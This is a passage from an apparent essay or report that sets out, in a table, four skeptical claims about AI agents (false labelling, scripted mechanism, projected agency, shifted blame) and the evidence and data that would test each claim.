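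Running the same task with a reduced harness would also help. If the loop still solves the task with only its tools and a general instruction, the removed parts did not contain the steps. Failure would be harder to interpret, because those parts may have contained the steps or only preserved the model's notes.

| Skeptical claim | Would count against it | Would support it | Data needed |
|---|---|---|---|
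| False labelling: many products sold as agents are not agents | In a random sample of products, nearly all meet a standard fixed in advance | Many fail the standard, or people secretly do the work | Harness code, full run logs and records of human input for every product in the sample |
| Scripted mechanism: even genuine agents follow steps people wrote | After an unforeseen change to a tool, systems in ordinary use often find a new route that no person wrote | They repeat the old steps, or succeed only where someone wrote a rule for the change | Harness code and written instructions; full logs of many runs before and after the change; records of human input; the same task run with the harness reduced |
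| Projected agency: people see more initiative than the systems have | Users correctly predict more initiative from a loop than from a script, whatever the label | Users expect initiative that the system does not show, especially when its label is "agent" | Predictions made before the run, with labels assigned at random; full run logs to check them |
| Shifted blame: the label moves blame from firms to software | For the same harm, people and courts hold the firm equally responsible whether it sold an "agent" or a "tool" | The firm receives less blame or pays less when the product is an "agent" | Experiments that change only the label; contracts, court filings and judgments; run logs and records of human input that show who could have prevented the harm |
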